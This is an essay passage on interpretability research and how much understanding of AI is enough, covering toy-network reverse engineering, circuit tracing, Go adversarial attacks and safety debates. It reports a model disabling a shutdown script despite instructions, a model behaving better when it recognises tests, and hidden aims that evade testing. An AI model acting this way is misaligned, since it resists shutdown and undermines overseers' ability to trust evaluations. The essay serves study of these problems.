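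They could then measure the five frequencies throughout training, and found that the network built the circular method between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, while it was still doing badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Ordinary testing would have missed this. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as a rule that keeps weights small removed what the network had memorised. But they had no general way to predict when such a change would come.

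Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. That is a fair description of their work on the main method, but they did not fully understand the network. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the neuron's variation. The formula fitted the other 79 less well. The researchers also had only a black-box understanding of the layer of neurons. They knew what went into it and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other.

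They acknowledged that the work took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more and bigger mechanisms to do much harder tasks.

### The clock and the pizza

Other researchers soon found that a small change in a network's design could lead it to learn a different method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method described above the Clock and the other method the Pizza. Networks with a similar structure often learned the Pizza, and some ran several imperfect copies of it at once.

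A Pizza network takes the midpoint between two points on the circle. To add 3 and 5 on an ordinary clock face, it finds their midpoint, which lies in the direction of 4. Doubling that angle gives 8, the right answer. The method is weaker for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 3 and 9, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. In the formula, each cosine is multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

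Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how the layer of neurons doubles the angle. They studied networks that add modulo 59. Write K for 2πk/59. Each neuron has its own offset φ and contributes roughly one thin rectangle to the area under a curve, and the total area is

∫ ReLU[cos(K(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(Kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(K(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The neurons are estimating an integral by adding up rectangles, as students do when they first learn calculus.

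Yip and colleagues also explained why the scores of their Pizza network fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. They traced this to a weaker signal in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Earlier researchers had identified the main method correctly but missed this signal, which makes up for the method's weakness when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The new explanation also had exceptions, since every neuron had the matching frequencies it predicts in only 100 of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained.

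Researchers have disagreed more sharply about networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five or six objects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the explanation of modular addition to these tasks. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated its experimental setup exactly and reached different conclusions. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then described structure that both papers had missed and offered an explanation that combined the two earlier ones. The researchers had complete access to tiny networks doing tasks that mathematicians fully understand, and plausible explanations still turned out to be incomplete.

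*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks from the training process to the finished weights. For this one task, researchers now have much of the algorithmic transparency that Lipton found missing in 2016.

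### Turning explanations into proofs

Plausible explanations of a network can be wrong, so researchers have looked for a stricter test than whether they fit the network's behavior. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned explanations into proofs about a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

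A network of this kind uses attention, the part of a transformer that determines which inputs to draw information from. Gross and colleagues found that the attention a number receives is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37. The network then copies the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers has little effect.

The simplest proof of the network's accuracy runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without using this explanation. A proof that uses the explanation can skip most of those inputs, for instance by considering only lists with at most three different numbers. The accuracies in the table are averages over the 151 networks.

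| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first and still guarantees 95% accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to use such proofs to grade an explanation. A more faithful explanation should lead to a higher guaranteed accuracy, a shorter proof, or both.

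By this standard, earlier explanations of the rearrangement networks did poorly, because Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from them. With their own explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. Yip and colleagues got a weaker result for their rectangles. The neurons' estimate of the integral was off by 3% to 5%, but they could prove only that it was off by no more than 48% to 70%. They attributed the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the network places its rectangles.

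The drop to 70.2% in the table has a similar cause. Whatever the explanation leaves out looks like noise, and a proof must assume that the noise does as much harm as possible. Even when the noise is small in practice, these worst-case errors add up from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues think this is a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

A proof about a neural network, like one about ordinary software, also needs a precise statement of the right answer. That statement is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for the task of giving a helpful reply.

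### Tracing a large model's steps

Researchers can't yet explain a whole language model as they did the addition network, so they usually explain its behavior on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic began by training a substitute for one part of the model, the layers of neurons. The substitute uses millions of "features", only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a word or the idea of being inside an acronym.

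For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph that shows which features influenced other features and the final output. One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG".

Ameisen and colleagues measured in several ways how much this captures. On a small 18-layer model, their largest substitute chose the same next word or word piece as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts where the original was wrong or was at least 80% confident, which made the test harder than average. To study a single prompt, they add a correction that makes the substitute's output match the original's exactly. Because the correction forces this match, it isn't evidence that the two work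 in the same way, so they also changed features and checked whether the original model responded as the graph predicted. It generally did, with some deviations.

The graphs are also too big to read. Simplifying one typically removes about nine tenths of its features and other points, but the simplified graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour and can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections. The method doesn't explain the model's attention, which it takes as given. In the acronym example, the word "National" seemed to have little influence, but the researchers suspect it acts mainly through attention.

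According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the work, only about 25% of prompts gave a satisfying insight. That figure depends on the researchers' judgement of what was satisfying, so it isn't comparable with the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for the addition network, which measures how well a formula fits. The 25% also doesn't mean that the researchers fully understood a quarter of the model's behaviour, because even a successful graph covers only part of what happens on one prompt. Anthropic wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

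### Training models that are easier to understand

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could do a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

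The network performed much worse on the task when the researchers removed the circuit, so it was using the circuit and had no good substitute elsewhere. But the figure of 16 only compares the sizes of circuits for a few simple tasks. It doesn't measure how much of the network's whole behaviour people could explain. The researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections.

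*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tests whether each weight has an explanation. The study covered weight-sparse networks and, for comparison, an ordinary network with about 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse networks passed the study's checks, far more than in ordinary ones. For sparse networks, people are getting closer to the decomposability that Lipton described. But people can explain many individual weights without understanding what they all do together, just as a programmer can understand each function in a large program and still miss how the functions interact.

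Most networks in use are not sparse, so the OpenAI researchers also trained sparse networks alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. If the translation is faithful, people could study the sparse network to learn about the ordinary one. This method has the same weakness as Anthropic's substitute model, because the sparse and ordinary networks may produce the same output in different ways.

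### Words a model doesn't say

Some of the newest research tries to identify what a large model is representing at a given moment without tracing every step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a method for this called the Jacobian lens. The researchers calculate how a small change in the numbers at one layer of the model would affect the words it produces then or later, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. They then apply this average to the model's internal activity on a new prompt to get a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to say at some point.

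When the researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens's list of words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other tests, the lens showed signs that a model had detected a bug in code or identified its situation as a possible evaluation.

When the researchers suppressed these representations to test whether they matter, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the representations to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and deliberately control. The comparison is about what the representations do, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *J-Space*, an outside author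 reproduced a small example on an open model, so the method works at least partly on models from other companies.

The suppression experiment shows that these representations are important, but it doesn't measure what percentage of the model's behaviour they explain. The lens also leaves out most of the model's activity, including most of its features. It finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, unless researchers extend it, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

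Even a perfect list of words would not show a model's makers the algorithm it uses. If "bug" appears while the model processes faulty code, they learn that it has probably detected a problem, but not how it found the bug or whether it would find the same one in a different program.

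## How much understanding of an AI system is enough?

The makers of a large language model can explain parts of its behaviour on some prompts, but nobody can explain the whole network. Whether that is enough depends on what people want to do with the model. DanielFilan, whose 2021 post prompted Hobson's questions about the square-root routine, set a standard that is about as demanding as possible.

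### Everything a Go program knows

One challenge was to know everything about the board game Go that the best Go program had learned. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In 2021 the strongest publicly available program was KataGo, which learned by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. People who found KataGo too hard to understand could build and study a clearer program instead, but it had to play as well as the best one.

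The post gives two tests of understanding. To pass the prediction test, a person must be able to say how the program would respond to a new strategy, such as copying its moves, without trying it in a game. To pass the rewriting test, they must be able to write a new program that plays just like the old one, without copying its numbers.

Hobson objected to both, arguing that there is no general way to find out what a program does except by running it, and that a person can't do KataGo's calculations by hand. The reply was that a person only has to predict what a single program does, and may use other programs they wrote themselves to help. An inexact description would be enough if it captured all the relevant details.

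The rewriting test has a different problem. If another team trained a similar program from different random starting numbers, it might play equally well but choose different moves in many positions. The original starting numbers may have been chosen arbitrarily, so nobody could work them out from the principles of Go. At best, a rewritten program could play as well as the original and choose its moves for similar reasons.

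Richard Ngo, another commenter, thought the argument relied too heavily on the word "know". He wrote that a trained network knows things about Go in much the way a dog knows things about running. Turning an athlete's instincts into a list of statements seemed wildly unmanageable to him, and he worried that several plans for AI safety relied on very optimistic expectations about this kind of research. DanielFilan answered that the statements could be as simple as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". He granted that success would take a massive effort, and said he would be surprised if it took fewer than ten person-years. The seL4 proof took twice that, even though seL4's developers had designed it to be provable.

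A commenter called Nisan suggested the weaker goal of having a system that could correctly explain, on request, any move, position or principle as the program understands it. No person would have to know all the answers at once. This is close to understandability in principle, and it is a much more plausible goal than full understanding. But another commenter pointed out that people would still have to think of the right questions.

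### The question nobody asked

Eighteen months later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in KataGo that its users had apparently never thought to look for. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play better than the best humans, yet it played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

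For most of each game it lost, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

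Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and analysed their games with it since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Their practical understanding of the program served these users well for studying normal games, but none of these users could have passed the prediction test for this strategy.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes properly, although amateurs learn about them easily. A person who learned all the Go knowledge encoded in KataGo, and nothing else, might have the same blind spot. Meeting the challenge might therefore not be enough, because predicting how a program will behave also requires knowing what it gets wrong.

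### Getting answers on demand

Nisan's weaker goal is also some way off. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight language models why the chess program Stockfish ranks one move above another. Each model had to write its explanation as a rule that is true or false of any position, such as "the player to move has the safer king". A good rule should be true of positions that keep the advantage and false of positions that lose it, even when the two look almost the same.

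Each rule's score was its worst result on three groups of unseen positions. Anthropic's model Fable 5 scored 3.1% when simply asked for an explanation. With the new method, in which a model first builds a collection of generally useful rules and a program then picks the ones that fit, it scored 29.6%, the best result of the eight. Because only the worst group counts, a rule that answered by tossing a coin would average about 35%. A low score therefore means that many of a model's rules failed badly on at least one group, not that the model explained few moves. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good continuations from the bad in one game, but it was also true of a similar-looking position in which the advantage had gone.

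Chess masters preferred the new method's explanations about 60% of the time, and the method also found useful concepts in Go. Press and Golubev tested whether the ideas hold up in other positions, but they don't claim that the ideas match the program's internal reasoning. Nisan, however, had asked for an explanation of the move as the program understands it.

People have learned some things from such programs without being able to explain the programs fully. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and selected those that didn't appear in human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied example positions, and all four did better afterward. This is a small version of another of Nisan's suggestions, a one-year course that would teach a professional what the program has learned.

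Professional Go players have also changed how they play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in games from 1980 to 2026. Since a program first beat a top professional in 2016, professionals have left more of these areas unsettled at once, as the programs do. This trend began after 2008, when Go programs were much weaker, so the stronger programs can't be its only cause.

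### Is ordinary software any better?

Someone who dislikes the demand for full understanding can point out that ordinary software doesn't meet it either. The argument goes like this:

1. Nobody fully understands a large ordinary program.
2. People reasonably rely on such programs anyway.
3. Nobody fully understands a large neural network.
4. So the lack of full understanding is no reason to trust neural networks less than ordinary software.

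Nobody understands all the parts of an ordinary program together, but a competent person can usually find out what any one part does. Nobody understands all the parts of a neural network together either, and the problem is worse because nobody can yet say what many of the individual parts do.

The premise about reliance holds only under certain conditions. People can reasonably rely on a program they don't fully understand if interfaces limit what they need to know, tests and proofs cover the behaviour they care about, or somebody could find the cause of a failure in time. The argument therefore succeeds against anyone who demands full understanding of AI but not of ordinary software. A critic can still object that neural networks lack some of the things that make it reasonable to rely on ordinary software.

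*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes an objection of this kind. It contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, and predicted with some confidence what would happen if they changed one. The supplement argues that they wouldn't have put a part in the machine without knowing what it did.

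That may be true of Deep Blue, but it isn't true of programmers in general. The programmers of *Quake III* used a constant that baffled whoever wrote the comment beside it. The man who copied the NCHNGE line guessed what it was for. Programmers now accept AI-written code that one of them compared to a landmine. Knowing every part of a system also helps less in predicting what it will do than it may seem to. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have beaten Kasparov themselves, so they couldn't have worked out its moves in their heads.

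Even so, a neural network differs from badly documented code in three ways. First, a maintainer can often work out an author's lost reasons, because people write code in ways others recognise, whereas nobody wrote the network's weights.

It is also harder to look something up in a language model than in ordinary code. The supplement describes a case from 2024, when language models commonly answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When they asked the small model about the two numbers, some of the most active positions were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those positions, the model gave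 the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that finding such a fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial.

Finally, ordinary code and AI systems differ in how they can be repaired. Changing one line fixed Bloch's binary search for lists of any length. KataGo's developers tried to repair its blind spot by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but after more training, the attacking program used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the repaired version.

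Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences, and all of them failed:

| Defence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Practise on positions that people chose by hand | A new attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply |
| Train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds | A new attack won 81% of games, with less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defender |
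| Use a different type of neural network | Ring attacks still worked |

People found the new rings only slightly different from the old ones and no harder to defend against. Bloch's repair corrected a rule, whereas the extra training apparently changed how KataGo played in positions like the examples without teaching it the rule that a human beginner learns.

Koen Holtman, commenting on a post by the AI researcher David Krueger, compared a neural network to a program that an amateur with no knowledge of the subject has adjusted until it passes every test. He wrote that software engineers who need provable safety long ago gave up trying to prove such code safe, and instead write new code with the proof in mind. The seL4 team wrote its code this way.

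### Understanding as a route to safety

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues what its makers intend. The understandability principle is that the more people understand of what goes on inside an AI, the more likely they are to align it. Hardly anyone disputes the principle in this broad form. Arbital's *Effability principle* describes Yudkowsky's more specific version, in which insight into the deep structure of the AI's thinking is what helps.

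The example is expected utility, a standard theory of choice. It scores each action by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

Suppose a robot gives cheese a value of 1 and no cheese a value of 0. It estimates that jumping will reach the cheese with probability 0.8 and climbing with probability 0.5, so it jumps. The shelf turns out to be too high, so the robot lowers its estimate for jumping to 0.1 and climbs instead. Its behaviour changed only because its estimate for jumping changed, and it still values cheese as before.

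People who distinguish values from beliefs can try to build an AI with fixed, known goals and flexible beliefs. Without that distinction, people may think an AI must be free to change its goals to adapt to a changing world. Arbital suggests that other ideas this important may be missing, and that attempts at alignment could fail without them.

The example shows how useful one idea can be, but the makers of today's language models don't write down a table of values. They may know from the theory to look for something like one, but not where to find it among billions of weights. Arbital also describes a rival, the supervisability principle, which says developers should concentrate on the AI's behaviour. They can compare behaviour directly with what people do, but they have no trusted example to compare its inner parts with. That is a reasonable place to start, but like all trust based on past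 results, it can fail if conditions change.

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, made the best-known case for looking inside. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and he wrote in 2025 that the lack of understanding of AI was essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because somebody programmed it to. Nobody programmed a language model to choose one word over another. (The contrast is true of an app's features but not of its bugs, which nobody programmed on purpose either.)

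His main worry was deception, because good behaviour in tests is poor evidence if a model might be deceiving its testers. He wanted something like a medical scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027, and bet that the field would have a dependable scan within five to ten years. He described the situation as a race because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

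According to Amodei, Anthropic had found about 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found at most 3% of the model's concepts. Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from this research, which is a reason to treat his optimism with some care.

### Can researchers leave parts unexplained?

Krueger (2022), in *Cars and Elephants*, questioned whether researchers should try to reverse-engineer neural networks at all. He compared the choice to that of someone who needs a safe vehicle and has a broken car and a healthy elephant. They could repair the car, or study the elephant until they knew how to make it predictable. If advanced AI works on simple, understandable principles, he argued, it may be easier to build a system from those principles than to extract them from a trained network. If it doesn't,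 reverse-engineering the network won't produce a safe system either. He called the argument handwavy, and suspected that people may be unable to fully understand such systems even with the right tools.

John Wentworth replied that nobody yet knows the principles for designing a system that can do what these networks do, even a faulty one, and that people study the networks to learn those principles. Neel Nanda, who worked on the addition network, added that researchers might be able to recognise the pieces of a network and see how they produce some behaviour without knowing how to assemble such pieces themselves.

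In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt argued that researchers don't have to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some evidence about whether it is lying. Krueger agreed that this must be true to some extent, but thought people probably would have to understand such details to determine whether a model is lying. Another commenter hoped interpretability could at least set limits on what a model might do. Scott Emmons asked how anyone could guarantee such limits while part of the model remained unexplained.

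How much understanding is enough depends partly on how a network divides up its work. Steiner (2022) argued in *Take 1* that networks "leak", because many parts weakly influence many others, and these weak influences matter to the result. Researchers can describe the large flows of information, but there are finer and finer corrections on top of them. A commenter called beren replied that perhaps 20% of a network's circuits account for 80% of what it does. Deception would need coordination across much of the network, so it should show up among those circuits.

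Steiner accepted the 80% if "work" means reducing the loss, but denied that this makes the rest unimportant. Researchers often measure a language model's loss in bits. A word adds one bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose some ability matters for only one word in a thousand, but raises the probability of that word from 1/1,024 to almost 1. The ability reduces the loss by about ten bits on that word, but by only about 0.01 bits per word on average. A researcher who explained circuits in order of their effect on the average loss would reach the circuit for this ability very late, though it might be the ability to do advanced mathematics or to notice a test.

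So beren's estimate could be right and still give little reassurance. It would help people who want to know how a model usually works, but it would help people worried about deception only if deception involves the large circuits, which is a guess.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further in a post, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He pointed out that researchers mainly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact and had predicted little with it. He disputed that it would reveal deception or help people foresee what future systems will do. Ngo, who had been so sceptical about the Go challenge, strongly disagreed. He wrote that big scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* adds that a sweeping critique has a lot to prove, because it has to show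 that the research would fail to improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures.

### From full explanations to useful ones

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind had since turned from complete reverse engineering to work it could test on today's models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

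The team's own account, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, attributes past successes to very incomplete but useful understanding. In its main example, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% when Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved especially well in them. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

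They could do this without knowing how the model recognises tests. They needed only a rough idea of where the recognition showed up and a simple way to reduce it. The result proves that the 0% was misleading, but the true rate may not be 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem.

In another case, the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut it down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The explanation is convincing because it led to a correct prediction, though it covers only this one behaviour.

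The team recommends that researchers avoid fooling themselves by choosing a concrete task on which they can measure success and trying the simplest methods first. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly propose judging interpretability research by whether it lets people make decisions or take action outside the field.

Critics of this change fear that researchers will stop trying to understand. One commenter on the DeepMind account asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team admitted that the objection might be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it thought too many already did because they enjoy that kind of work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the sharper criticism that the two aims don't coexist. It argues that if researchers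 have to beat methods that don't involve looking inside the model, only work that improves the score will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand more.

The history of the simplex method supports both sides. People used it successfully for decades without knowing why it was fast, and mathematicians who kept studying the question found the explanation. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers the view that AI is a kind of engineering, so results should guide it and deeper theories can wait. It replies that even someone who held this view should hope that others were doing the analysis.

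Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than their headlines suggest. A scan with a high probability of finding most problems would not require anyone to understand the whole network. They disagree about how reliable such a scan can become.

### What each task requires

Four common tasks require very different kinds of knowledge about an AI model:

| Task | What people have to know | Is partial understanding enough? |
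|---|---|---|
| Use a model for a particular job | How often it goes wrong on that kind of job, and how to notice | Yes, if they can check the results or mistakes do little harm |
| Fix a fault | What sets it off, what change removes it, and what else the change affects | Often, if they also test variations of the fault |
| Predict the model in new conditions | What the behaviour depends on, and whether that will still hold | Sometimes, if they understand the cause of that behaviour |
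| Rule out a hidden aim | That the model won't pursue the aim in any situation it could meet | Not with today's methods |

Black-box understanding is enough for many uses. A Go player who reviews ordinary games with KataGo loses very little by not knowing about the rings. A translator who can read both languages can use a language model's draft without knowing how the model produced it.

Fixing a fault takes more understanding. The Gemini case needed only a clearer instruction, and the wrong answer about 9.11 needed a rough idea of what some positions inside the model stood for. But suppressing everything connected with dates might well cause mistakes on questions that really are about dates, so anyone making such a repair has to test more than the original question. The repairs to KataGo passed the obvious test but failed against a slightly different ring.

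To predict a model's behaviour in new conditions, people need to know why it behaves as it does in familiar ones. Someone who knew why Lipton's pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk could have foreseen that it would fail if doctors used it to decide whom to treat, even without understanding the rest of the model. A language model is used in an enormous variety of situations, so people would need such an explanation for each behaviour they care about.

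A hidden aim is a goal that a model works towards, that its makers didn't intend, and that doesn't show in tests. Finding one once proves that the model has it, but to rule one out, people have to show that it is nowhere in the model. Anything they haven't explained therefore weakens their case, as it did in the proofs about small networks.

Thompson's corrupted login program shows the same difficulty in ordinary software. It worked correctly unless somebody typed the secret password. If that password had eight lower-case letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million would have one chance in 209,000 of finding it. A model with a hidden aim could be harder to catch, because it might recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

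Wheeler's check for such attacks requires the compiler's source code. A neural network's weights have no source code to compare them with, and the training code doesn't specify what aims the weights should produce.

People can sometimes make the question less urgent by limiting what a model can do. A model without access to a company's bank account can't empty it, whatever its aims. The code that denies access is ordinary software that people can read, test and perhaps prove correct. This protection is weaker if the model wrote that code and nobody has checked it.
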